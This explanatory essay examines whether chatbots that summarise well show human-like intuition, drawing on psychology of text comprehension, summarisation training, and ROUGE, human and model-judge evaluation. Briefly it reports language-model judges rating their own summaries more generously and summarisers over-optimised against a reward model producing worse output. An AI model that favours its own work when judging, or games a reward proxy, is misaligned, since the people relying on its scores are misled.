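# Whether good summarising by chatbots shows human-like intuition, and how the claim can be tested

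## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can condense a long document into a few sentences. Retkowski's *The current state of summarization* describes summarising as pulling the most important information out of a text and presenting it in shorter form. Deciding what is important is harder than shortening the text, and people usually credit a colleague who does it well with good judgement. Some people likewise claim that a chatbot that picks out the main points of an unfamiliar document must have a sense of what matters, much as an experienced human reader does.

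Today's chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical strength. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every connection at once, whether a slightly larger or smaller strength would have better predicted the word that actually came next. Each strength moves a little in that direction, and the process repeats over trillions of examples. Examples are plentiful because the next word in a document serves as the label, so nobody has to mark the right answers by hand, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton explained to Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. To write, the finished model picks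 a likely next word, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. Further training on instructions gets the model to respond to "summarise this article" with a summary, but programmers never write a rule for what makes a sentence important.

### From a good summary to an intuitive reader

The inference from the summary to the sense of what matters has five links:

1. The summary is fluent: smooth, grammatical and well organised.
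2. It is faithful: the document supports everything in it.
3. It selects well: it keeps the important information and leaves out the rest.
4. The good selection rests on comprehension. The model has built a representation of what the document says and implies, and that representation would also support inferences and answers to new questions.
5. The comprehension works like human intuition.

Any of these claims can be true even if the next one is false. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee collected almost 5,000 summaries of scientific papers from ten prominent chatbots and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73 per cent of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the figure is a poor guide to current error rates, but it shows that readable prose is little guarantee of accuracy.

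A summary can also be faithful but leave out the wrong things. David Chisnall, a sceptic about the technology, wrote in a 2024 forum post that email summarisers from Microsoft and Apple dropped the obvious signs of a phishing scam and kept the instruction to click on a link. Such a summary may misstate nothing in the email, but it omits the warning signs the recipient needed.

Good selection, in turn, does not require comprehension. A program that copies the opening sentences of a newspaper report will often produce a respectable summary, because journalists put the main news first. The program relies on a shortcut, a surface cue that gives the right output without any grasp of the content. Comprehension also need not be intuitive. A model might understand a contract by working through it clause by clause in explicit written steps, which is close to the opposite of intuition.

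A reader can check fluency, faithfulness and selection by comparing the summary with the document. Claims about comprehension and intuition concern the process that produced the summary, so rereading the summary cannot settle them.

### Who makes the claim

*Language Models and Meaning*, an undated essay, rejects the view that a model might grasp how the meanings of words relate to one another even if nothing in its training connects words to the world. On this view, the model's ability to summarise, extend or rewrite a passage shows that grasp. The author finds the view compelling, but argues that a person who had learned an unknown language purely by predicting next words, with no contact with the things it describes, would not know when somebody was asking for a summary. The author concludes that the model appears to understand because readers who already know the language use that knowledge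 to interpret its output.

The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks because it leads readers to imagine what such a learner would be aware of. Whether the learner's selections would follow the content of the text is a separate question.

Chisnall is also a sceptic, but he shares the believers' main premise that summarising well requires understanding. He argues that summarising means discarding whatever does not contribute to the overall point and combining related things, which takes value judgements and therefore understanding. Since he thinks models have no understanding, he finds it unsurprising that their summaries are bad. Someone impressed by a chatbot's summaries can use the same premise to argue that the model does understand, and this argument gets stronger as summaries improve. Neither side has shown that selecting well requires understanding.

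Technical writing sometimes takes for granted a claim about how models summarise. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the technology, says that models summarise by identifying latent semantic representations, meaning internal encodings of what the texts are about. It illustrates this with a one-sentence summary of its own introduction. Such a summary is evidence of fluency and perhaps of good selection, but a claim about internal encodings needs evidence from inside the model.

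The most prominent source for the word "intuition" is Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. In his speech at the Nobel banquet, which BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* reproduces, he said that the new form of AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". He told Mounk that for most of the last century nearly everybody in the field based AI on logic, because they thought reasoning was what made people special. A minority started from perception, intuition and motor control, which other animals also have, and from the way brains learn by changing the strength of connections between neurons. Almost everything now called AI descends from the minority approach.

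Hinton's example of an intuition is a choice between two absurd statements: that all dogs are male and all cats female, or the other way round. Most men in his culture, he says, find the first more natural at once, and logic has nothing to do with it. His explanation is that the brain represents "cat" as a large set of active features, and does the same for "dog", "man" and "woman". For these men the features of "cat" overlap more with those of "woman" than with those of "man", so the pairing feels right without any intermediate steps. (Hinton also holds that predicting the next word really well forces a model to understand what was said, which is a stronger claim.)

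Extending this to summaries requires the further assumption that judging a sentence to be central to a document also works by matching overlapping features. That may well be right, but it would still leave open whether those features capture the document's content or only the surface marks that important sentences tend to have.

*Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) builds on Hinton's remark and likens language models to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's label for fast, automatic thinking. It calls the comparison a metaphor and denies that it implies anything about mental states. The comparison is also meant as a warning that such a system is associative and fluent, cannot correct itself, and needs human reason to govern it. A user who says a chatbot has an intuitive grasp of a document means nearly the opposite, that its judgement deserves trust.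 Both uses are possible because "intuition" can refer to several different things.

### Four senses of "intuition"

In people, these features tend to occur together. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whom Rosenbacke and colleagues quote, says that most of the time he knows what to do and can "feel it immediately", and he then spends his remaining time checking the move. His judgement is fast, draws on years of play, and comes with a feeling. He might struggle to say where the judgement came from. A machine could have only some of these features, so anyone who claims that a machine has intuition has to specify which ones they mean.

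Kahneman's sense is about speed and effort. Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, describes intuitions as "thoughts and preferences that come to mind quickly and without much reflection". In remarks printed in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2012 Bulletin* (2012) he made automaticity the defining feature of fast thinking, and contrasted it with effortful work such as a calculation that a driver abandons when turning left into traffic. (He also apologised for the terms System 1 and System 2, which he said his colleagues regard as almost sinful.)

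Response time is no use for applying this sense of intuition to machines, because computers do most things quickly. A better counterpart is whether a model answers straight away or first writes out step-by-step reasoning. Researchers can use behaviour to test for automatic judgement by varying the amount of reasoning and comparing the results, and by checking whether models fall for the trick questions that catch people who answer fast. However, being automatic is a weak requirement, since a pocket calculator also meets it.

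Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, had a more demanding definition. He called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", a phrase that Kahneman took up and that Farnam Street's *Daniel Kahneman and Herbert Simon on Intuition* repeats. A cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored from experience, and this supplies the answer. The psychologist Gary Klein collected cases of this among people who work under pressure. In one, which the course notes *Expertise* quote from his 1998 book *Sources of Power*, a fire crew sprays water on a house fire and it has less effect than it should. The lieutenant can't point to any danger but feels uneasy about being there, and he orders his men out. The floor where they had been standing then collapses into a fire below.

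Such stories favour the hunches that came true. Kahneman had studied biased judgement and Klein had studied skilled decisions, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed that the likely quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities.

Researchers can test for recognition through behaviour wherever there is a right answer to compare with. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of hunch that AI researchers have about experiments. Each of its 500 questions described an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a neural network on it, and asked which recipe would do best. The team had already run all three, so the right answer was known. The leading models scored about 76 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The best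 of ten human researchers scored 66 per cent on a subset of 50 questions. On a fixed set of 50 questions, longer step-by-step reasoning rarely changed a model's answer, so the judgement looks intuitive in Kahneman's sense as well as Simon's.

The same paper also tested a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that weighed 87 listed features of each question. It scored 74.2 per cent after the team fitted it to questions of the same type. This is a reason for caution, because adding up cues can evidently produce near-identical performance. Simon's definition of intuition is modest enough that the result might not have troubled him, but it should trouble anyone who takes the word as praise.

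A document has no single correct summary, because which points are important depends partly on who is reading and why. A test of whether a chatbot recognises the important points therefore has to use human readers' choices as its standard, and first establish that those readers agree with one another.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote about tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024) describes it as difficult to articulate because it is so deeply embedded in personal experience and skill. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) distinguishes it from fast System 1 responses because, in Polanyi's account of scientific discovery, partial clues give a researcher a direction to search in before there is any answer to recognise.

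Behaviour can only partly show whether a model has tacit knowledge of what is important. If the criteria a model lists for importance do not match what it keeps when a summary must be short, then its selections do not come from those criteria, as tacit knowledge would predict. But the list may also be plausible text with no connection to the selecting, and there may be no knowledge of importance behind either. Evidence from inside the model would help to decide between these explanations. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, namely as rules that a system represents implicitly and that causally affect its behaviour. Davies's notion is less demanding than Polanyi's, which makes it easier to look for in a machine.

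The last sense of "intuition" is the felt hunch, which is the lieutenant's unease itself, apart from the cues that caused it and the order that followed. A chatbot can write that something seems off about a document whether or not it feels anything. Testing for this sense requires evidence about experience, and there is no agreed way to obtain it. Similarly, Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that if the definition of understanding includes the subjective experience of it, the question of whether AIs understand may stay open forever.

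*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models have no episodic memory (a record of events they lived through), and that the numerical codes they use to store words capture similarity but not experience. This is a fair objection to crediting them with tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. It is weaker as an argument about feelings, because people with severe amnesia still have them. It has little bearing on recognition, because a system can learn regularities from trillions of examples without remembering any one of them.

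Engineers who use the word "intuition" tend to limit it to what they can measure. *Bongard* (2026) defines "machine intuition" as the ability to learn relationships within situations and to judge directly from them. A system could meet that definition without resembling a person in any other way. Anyone who calls its intuition human-like is also claiming, at the least, that the system succeeds and fails where people do.

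### A working definition of understanding

Comprehension, as the five-link chain uses the word, concerns a particular text. "Understanding" is broader and more disputed. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) review the competing accounts in *Machine understanding* without endorsing one. Many philosophers start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. James Woodward explains this "seeing" as the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" This is a good working definition because we can test it by observing behaviour, and it leaves open whether machines feel anything.

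Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference it makes with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the time up in a stored table of observations. The other computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. The table scores higher on a particular test, with the right answer for 83 per cent of the inputs against 76 per cent for the formula, which ignores air resistance. But only the formula can give an answer for a time that is missing from the table.

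A single good summary does not show that a model understood the text. Suppose a model summarises the report of a medical trial and states, correctly, that the drug halved the risk of stroke. A reader who understood the report could also say how the summary should change if the benefit had appeared only in patients over seventy, or if the comparison group had been sicker from the start. An experimenter can edit the report in these ways and ask the model for a new summary. A model that relies on surface cues should fail when an edit changes what the summary should say but leaves those cues in place.

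Ren and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their training recipes, changing the dataset but keeping the candidate recipes the same. Where the same recipe won on both datasets, models chose correctly 81 to 95 per cent of the time. Where the winner changed, accuracy fell to between 46 and 50 per cent. Across all the pairs, models switched their choice in only 6 to 23 per cent of cases. Never switching would get at most one of the two questions right whenever the winner changed, or 50 per cent, so the models did about as well on those pairs as if they had ignored the dataset. They could recognise a good recipe, often better than the human researchers could, but were poor at telling when a different dataset needed a different one.

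## How people and language models produce summaries

Teachers ask pupils for summaries to check whether they understood what they read, and psychologists have a detailed account of why this usually works. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues draw on several decades of that research in *Attention Flows* (2026). To summarise a story, a reader has to build a mental representation of it, judge which elements are important and restate them in a shorter form. On this view, a summary is evidence of the comprehension that produced it. A language model's summary should be treated as the same kind of evidence only if the model could not easily have produced it another way.

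### Three rules for reducing a text

In the classic account, *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (1978), the psychologist Walter Kintsch and the linguist Teun van Dijk represent a text as a list of propositions. A proposition is a small unit of meaning made up of a predicate and the things it applies to, so "the students complained" becomes (COMPLAIN, STUDENT). The reader takes in a few propositions at a time and checks whether they refer to anything already in short-term memory. If they don't, the reader searches further back or infers a missing link.

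Meanwhile, three rules condense the propositions into a gist:

- **Deletion** drops a proposition that the reader does not need for interpreting a later one.
- **Generalisation** replaces several propositions with one that covers them all. Cats, dogs and goldfish become "pets".
- **Construction** replaces a sequence of propositions with a single larger fact, of which they are the normal conditions, parts or consequences. Finding a table, ordering and paying become "she ate at a restaurant".

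The reader applies the rules repeatedly, with a stricter standard of relevance each time, until only something like a title remains. Relevance depends on the reader's goal. Kintsch and van Dijk give the example of a story from the *Decameron*. Someone who reads it for the plot will form a different gist from someone who reads it for what it reveals about women in fourteenth-century Italy.

Kintsch and van Dijk tried the model on a report about students who belonged to the Black Panther Party and suspected that the police were giving them traffic tickets because of their bumper stickers. The first paragraph contained 46 propositions, which the rules reduced in three stages to "an experiment was done". Undergraduates read the whole report, wrote down what they could recall, and then summarised it in 60 to 80 words. In the version of the model that best fitted the summaries written the same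 day, a detail that the reader had processed once had a 1.5 per cent chance of appearing. A relevant proposition had a 27.6 per cent chance of appearing for each stage of condensation it survived, so one that survived all three had a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.276)³, or about 62 per cent.

This helps explain why a person's summary is evidence of comprehension. Deletion can work on the text alone, but generalisation and construction produce statements that may not appear in it. They also require knowing things about the world, such as that paying is part of eating out.

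However, the model starts from a list of propositions prepared by hand, and it includes no theory of how readers draw inferences. Kintsch and van Dijk therefore used their own intuition to decide which generalisations and constructions a passage allowed. Their rules describe what happens to the important information, but the researchers still had to supply much of the judgement that people call intuitive.

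### Meaning beyond the wording

Later work added a further level of comprehension. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, distinguish the textbase, which represents what a text states, from the situation model, which represents the situation it describes and which readers build by combining the text with what they already know. In their example, a reader with only a textbase for a passage about heart valves might be able to repeat the passage and say that it was about valves, but could not work out how the heart functions. Kintsch and Rawson also compare ordinary skilled reading to perception, because readers reason deliberately only when their understanding breaks down. Such comprehension is already intuitive in Kahneman's sense of being automatic.

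A 1972 experiment shows the difference between remembering a sentence's wording and remembering the scene it describes. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) describes how John Bransford and colleagues told people that three turtles rested on a log and a fish swam beneath them. Many of these people later thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*, meaning the log. People who had heard that the turtles were *beside* the log rarely made this mistake. The change from "them" to "it" was the same in both cases, but only in the first did the two sentences describe the same scene, so the listeners had evidently remembered the scene.

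Knowledge of the subject can matter more than reading skill at this level. In another study that Zwaan and Radvansky review, third-grade football experts recalled 54 per cent of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little about football recalled 42 per cent.

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna developed with Charles Brainerd, instead distinguishes gist from exact wording. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, argues that people store the two separately and roughly in parallel, whereas earlier psychologists had assumed that people extract the gist from the wording and then discard the wording. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* gives the example of someone who reads "pine", "oak" and "willow". This person can reject "maple" as new by remembering the exact words, but may accept it if they rely on the gist, that the list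 named a few trees. Accepting it is more likely later on, because memory for exact wording fades faster.

Reyna's main evidence for separate storage is statistical. Soon after reading, people who correctly recognise a sentence are no more likely than others to accept a paraphrase of it by mistake. A week later they are more likely to, which suggests that both responses now rest on gist.

Reyna uses "intuition" for thinking that relies on gist, which gives a fairly precise meaning to the idea of an intuitive reader. She regards it as an advanced ability because adults depend on it more than children do and make more of the errors it causes. Her memory experiments are hard to repeat with a chatbot, which normally has a document's exact wording available throughout while summarising it. Checking whether chatbots make these same errors may be a better way to look for a human-like use of gist.

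### Copying and deleting

People do not always summarise the way Kintsch and van Dijk describe. Brown and Day (1983), in *Macrorules for Summarizing Texts*, tested how well people of different ages and levels of skill apply the rules. They prepared two texts of about 500 words, one on life in the desert and one on noise, and included material for each rule: trivial and repeated details to delete, lists to generalise, and topic sentences to select. They removed the topic sentence from some paragraphs, so the summariser had to invent one, which is roughly Kintsch and van Dijk's construction rule. Participants could look at the text while they wrote.

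Fifth-graders, who were about ten years old, deleted trivial and repeated material more than 90 per cent of the time, as university students did. Inventing a topic sentence was much harder. Fifth-graders did so in only 14 per cent of the places that called for it, and first-year university students in 49 per cent. Two graduate students who taught writing managed 84 per cent. (Brown and Day had picked these two partly because they did well on an earlier test of summarising, so their score is no guide to writing teachers in general.)

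The younger pupils mostly used what Brown and Day call the copy-delete strategy. They went through the text in order, decided whether to keep or drop each piece, and copied what they kept almost word for word. Students at a junior college did the same. They had no diagnosed reading problems but handled topic sentences about as well as seventh-graders. *An Automated Summarization Assessment Algorithm for Identifying Summarizing Strategies* also lists verbatim copying as common among students, but does not count it as summarising.

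Copying and deleting produces something that looks like a summary, and Brown and Day note that teachers accept it. They suspect the habit lasts because it partly works. A teacher who infers comprehension from an acceptable summary will therefore sometimes be wrong, although a pupil who copies may have understood the text and just taken the easy way out. The strongest evidence of comprehension is an accurate main point that the pupil could not have copied from the text.

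The two writing teachers also had trouble explaining how they summarise. When Brown and Day asked them beforehand, they gave only general advice, such as to be concise and include the main ideas. They described specific rules only when they talked aloud while working on a text. People's general statements about how they summarise are thus a poor guide to what they do, and there is little reason to expect a chatbot's to be better.

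### How a language model learns to summarise

A language model's training text includes many summaries alongside the texts they summarise, such as the abstracts of scientific papers, the headlines of news reports, and the short versions that forum users add to their posts after "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). A network predicts the words of an abstract better if it has learned which parts of a paper usually reappear there. Training therefore strengthens any connections in the network that improve this prediction, whether they capture the paper's argument or only the usual position of its conclusions.

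In 2019 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI showed that this exposure is enough to give a model a rudimentary ability to summarise. They had not trained their model, GPT-2, specifically for the task, but when they put "TL;DR:" at the end of a news article, it continued with text that resembled a summary. On a measure of word overlap with human summaries, its output barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.

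Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, made a large improvement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by training on people's preferences. They showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then trained a second network, called a reward model, to give the preferred summary a higher score. For a post x, a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected summary y₀, the training pushes up the value of

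σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. In the last step the language model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its earlier style.

In 61 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion adjustable connections to the ones the Reddit users had written themselves. For a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. When the team optimised too hard for the reward model's scores, the scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less. The method teaches a model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. Those scores only approximate people's preferences, and people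 may prefer a summary for reasons other than its choice of content.

Training on human preferences has since become standard in building chatbots, and developers have added rewards that a program can calculate. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick out evidence from a long document, summarise it in light of a particular question, and then answer that question. They first trained the models on 4,228 worked examples, then on 2,419 more with a reward based on the answer, the evidence and the summary. The reward for the summary depended on how long a sequence of words it shared, in the same order, with a reference summary.

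These methods reward predicting the right words, pleasing a judge or matching a reference, and none rewards comprehension directly. Comprehension may still develop because it helps with all three, as Hinton argues for prediction, but shortcuts that help will develop too.

When a chatbot summarises a document, the document is part of its input. The network generates each new word using a mechanism called attention. At each position, it computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for every word so far in the document and the unfinished summary. The more closely a word's key matches the query, the more weight that word's information has in the prediction. Every layer of the network makes many of these comparisons in parallel.

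A language model outputs one word at a time, with no built-in step for working out the gist before it starts writing. It may still form a gist internally, because it can compute things that matter only several sentences later. Many current models also write out step-by-step reasoning before the summary, and can list the main points there. Knowing the general design is therefore not enough to tell how a model selects its content.

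### Three shortcuts to a passable summary

The simplest shortcut is to copy a news report's opening sentences. As late as 2017, Abigail See, Peter Liu and Christopher Manning found that an article's first three sentences scored 40.3 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, slightly above the 39.5 scored by their own neural summariser. *Developing a gist-extraction typology based on journalistic lead writing* treats writing an opening sentence as extracting the gist, so a program that copies the sentence relies on the journalist's comprehension.

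Another shortcut is to take the sentences that share the most vocabulary with the rest of the text. TextRank, which Rada Mihalcea and Paul Tarau published in 2004, adapts the method that Google used to rank web pages. It links two sentences whenever they have words in common, and the strength of the link, w, grows with the number of shared words. Each sentence i then receives a score from its neighbours j:

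S(i) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ / Wⱼ) × S(j)

where Wⱼ is the total strength of all the links to sentence j. A sentence scores highly if it has strong links to other sentences that score highly. The program repeats the calculation until the scores settle, and then prints the top sentences. It needs no information about what any word means.

A model can also draw on what other people have written about a text. Famous books have plot summaries, study guides and reviews, many of which are probably in the training data. The nine models that Hicke and colleagues tested could summarise 150 novels from the title and author alone. The models' summaries shared little exact wording with Wikipedia's, but a model can reproduce a plot from its training data without repeating anybody's sentences.

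Position in a document and repeated vocabulary predict what goes into summaries, so a network trained on summaries could learn to use these cues without literally running TextRank. A chatbot may combine them with remembered material and some comprehension, in proportions that vary from one document to the next.

### A worked example

These routes often lead to similar summaries, which makes them hard to tell apart. They separate when a text implies its main point and never states it, as in this invented passage:

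> The Pellow ferry has crossed the river since 1911, and its brass bell still rings before every departure. Passengers can buy tea at the ferry café and watch the river from green benches on the deck. In March the county opened a road bridge two hundred metres upstream, with no toll. The ferry carried ninety passengers a day in February and eleven a day in May. One of its two pilots now drives a school bus. The café used to open daily but now opens only on Sundays. Ruth Hale, who owns the boat, usually has the deck painted in June, but this year she has not ordered any paint. Last week she asked a scrapyard what it pays for steel and brass.

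Deletion removes the bell, the tea and the benches. Generalisation turns the pilot's new job, the café's shorter hours and the missing paint order into "the ferry business is winding down", and the two daily counts into "the ferry has lost most of its passengers". Construction then links these statements with the free bridge and the call to the scrapyard as causes, parts and consequences of a single event. This produces a summary such as "A free new bridge has taken the ferry's passengers, and the owner seems to be preparing to close it."

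No sentence in the passage states this. The word "seems" is there because Hale could have another reason for asking about scrap. In their rules, Kintsch and van Dijk strictly require the gist to follow from the text, but they accept that real readers also infer it from incomplete information.

Relying on the opening sentence produces a summary about a ferry that has run since 1911 and has a brass bell. The summary is fluent and faithful to the source, but useless to anyone who wants to know what is happening to the ferry.

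TextRank ranks the sentence about tea highest. If we link sentences by the nouns they share, and leave out the method's correction for sentence length, that sentence is linked to four others. It shares "ferry" and "river" with the opening, "ferry" and "passengers" with the passenger counts, "café" with the café's hours, and "deck" with the painting. It scores 2.13, compared with 1.44 for the opening sentence and 1.06 for the passenger counts. The sentence about the bridge shares no nouns with any other, so it gets the lowest possible score, 0.15.

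The same gap before the sentence about the bridge has the opposite effect on a human reader. In Kintsch and van Dijk's model, readers infer a link when a sentence has none to what came before. Here they infer that the bridge crosses the same river and that people no longer need the ferry, which is the key to understanding the whole passage.

Nobody has published a summary of the passage, so a model cannot reproduce one from its training data. But stories about a new road ruining an old business are common, so the model could still guess the implied point from a few details, such as a bridge, a fall in passengers and a scrapyard. A passage whose implied point goes against the familiar pattern would be a better test.

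### Does ChatGPT only shorten?

Gerben Wierda, who writes about IT strategy, argued in *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind* (2024) that ChatGPT "shortens the text" when asked for a summary. He had given it a long policy paper on Dutch pensions, and its output left out the main proposals. Like Chisnall, he thinks that summarising requires understanding. He imagined a text in which thirty-five sentences lead up to the main point in the thirty-sixth. A program that shortens everything proportionally may well lose that sentence.

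The distinction is sound and close to the one Brown and Day drew between copying and inventing. His evidence that ChatGPT falls on the wrong side of it consisted of a few examples from models that are now well out of date.

In Peters and Chin-Yee's study of science summaries, chatbots were about five times as likely as human experts to overgeneralise a finding, and asking them to be accurate made this worse, according to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*. This bears on the objection because a model that turns "the drug was effective in this trial" into "the drug is effective" has changed the claim as well as its length. It has generalised beyond what the text supports. But most of that change comes from cutting the words "in this trial", which is the sort of thing Wierda means by shortening.

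More recent models can find the important information in a long document, at least when they know what they are looking for. In a preliminary experiment, Xia and colleagues had one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, answer questions about documents that averaged about 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and it got 72.6 per cent right. When they replaced each document with a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that was about 3 per cent as long, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. The summaries must have kept the information that mattered. However, Claude had seen the questions, and may have worked out some of the answers while summarising. A user who types only "summarise this" gives the model much less guidance.

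Hicke and colleagues gave models a human-written plot summary of a novel and one chapter at a time, and asked which sentences of the summary described that chapter. On a measure that penalises both missed and false matches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88 out of 100, while matching by shared vocabulary scored 22. Models can therefore connect a summary with its source where the wording gives little help, which is hard to explain if all they can do is cut text. The test covered only four novels, all out of copyright and with plot summaries on Wikipedia, so the stories may have been in the models' training data.

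## What ratings of summaries measure

The claim that chatbots summarise well usually rests on scores from a formula, human raters or another language model. All three can give high marks to a summary that misstates the document or misses its point.

### Counting shared words

The cheapest method compares a summary with a reference, which is a summary of the same document that a person has written. Chin-Yew Lin published the standard version, ROUGE, in 2004. Its simplest form, ROUGE-1, depends on how many words the two texts share:

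ROUGE-1 = 2m / (r + c)

where m is the number of shared words, r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the summary under test. The score is 1 if the two texts contain exactly the same words and 0 if they have none in common. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words instead. ROUGE-L replaces m with the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. (The word-overlap figures in the previous section come from this family of measures.)

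Suppose the reference for a medical trial is "The drug halved the risk of stroke in patients over seventy." Two other summaries would score as follows:

| Summary | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug doubled the risk of stroke in patients over seventy. | No | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Among people older than seventy who took the drug, strokes were half as common. | Yes | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

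The false summary shares ten of its eleven words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 10 / (11 + 11), or 0.91. The correct summary shares only "the", "drug" and "seventy", so its score is 2 × 3 / (11 + 14), or 0.24.

Researchers average ROUGE scores over thousands of summaries, so a few unusual cases have little effect. But Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) note in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that such scores match human judgement less well when language models wrote the summaries. Part of the reason is that shared words are a poor guide to which information a summary selects and how that information is organised.

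### Asking people

Researchers often ask people to score a summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (how well its sentences fit together), relevance or informativeness (how much of the important content it includes), faithfulness and conciseness. Others only ask which of two summaries is better, which doesn't show whether the rater preferred the content or the prose.

A rater can judge coherence from the summary alone, but judging faithfulness or informativeness requires reading the document, which takes far longer. Abigail Eisenstadt, a writer on the press team of the journal *Science*, wrote in Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025) that someone who hasn't read the paper won't notice if a summary leaves out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice.

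Studies often report how closely raters agree. High agreement means that they share a standard, but it might be the wrong one, such as how smoothly the prose reads.

### Checking each claim

A more direct test of faithfulness is to split the summary into single claims, check whether the document supports each one, and report the proportion that are supported. This catches the unsupported claim that the drug "doubled" the risk. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes two automated checks of faithfulness from the software company Vectara. One is a model built to detect unsupported content. The other, FaithJudge, is a language model that judges summaries using errors that people have labelled.

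Checking the claims in a summary does not show what the summary leaves out. The summary of the Pellow ferry passage that mentions only 1911 and the brass bell would get full marks. The method also needs a rule about background knowledge. If only the document counts as support, a writer who adds a correct explanation of a technical term loses marks. If the checker may also search the web, a true statement that appears nowhere in the document will pass.

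### Language models as judges

A language model can also read the document and score the summaries, which costs much less than paying people. Liu and colleagues compared five models' judgements with those of human raters. When comparing two summaries, a model chose the same one as the majority of raters 72 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the quality being judged, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

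Models also tend to favour their own writing. When Claude's scores for its own summaries were included with those of the other four judges, the human lead over Claude on faithfulness fell from 0.49 points to 0.26. To move the average that far, Claude must have been more than a point more generous than the other judges (5 × 0.23 = 1.15), on a scale from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues therefore left out each model's scores for its own work. Leaving out these scores does not remove any tastes that the models share because of similar training.

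### People against models in 2026

The title *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* is a reply to *Summarization is (almost) dead*, a 2023 paper in which Xiao Pu and colleagues reported that people preferred models' summaries to human ones. Liu and colleagues tested five models from spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The test material was Chinese web novels, research papers to be explained to the public, groups of news articles about the same event, videos of scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. Each item already had a human summary.

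The team recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform. Of the 787 people who took a qualifying test, 167 passed by giving scores close enough to those of five subject experts. For each of 1,820 documents, three raters received the source and six summaries in random order, without knowing where the summaries came from. They scored each summary on four qualities and then ranked all six.

People ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the material. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence.

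The human summaries were public, so the models might have seen them in training. To check whether this affected the result, the team had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries without help from AI, with up to two hours for each. The table shows the average human lead, in points, over the five models, first with the published summaries and then with the new ones. A minus sign means the models led.

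| Material | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.38 | −0.10 → −0.08 |
| Science for the public | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.37 → 0.45 | −0.11 → −0.08 |
| News | 0.38 → 0.44 | 0.32 → 0.38 | −0.06 → −0.08 |
| Scientific talks | 0.35 → 0.39 | 0.29 → 0.32 | −0.12 → −0.09 |
| EU law | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.44 | −0.05 → −0.05 |

Contamination therefore does not explain the human lead, and if anything it helped the models. However, the new writers had met the same qualifying standard as the raters, so they may have shared the raters' ideas about what a summary should contain. Those ideas came from the five experts. Some of the novels may also exceed 100,000 characters, and the raters probably did not all read every source in full.

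The model judges also ranked the human summary higher, in 70 to 95 per cent of comparisons, even though any preferences they shared with the competing models should have favoured those models' summaries. In their scores for the science papers, the human summaries' lead on informativeness grew from 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers to 0.54 for the longest third.

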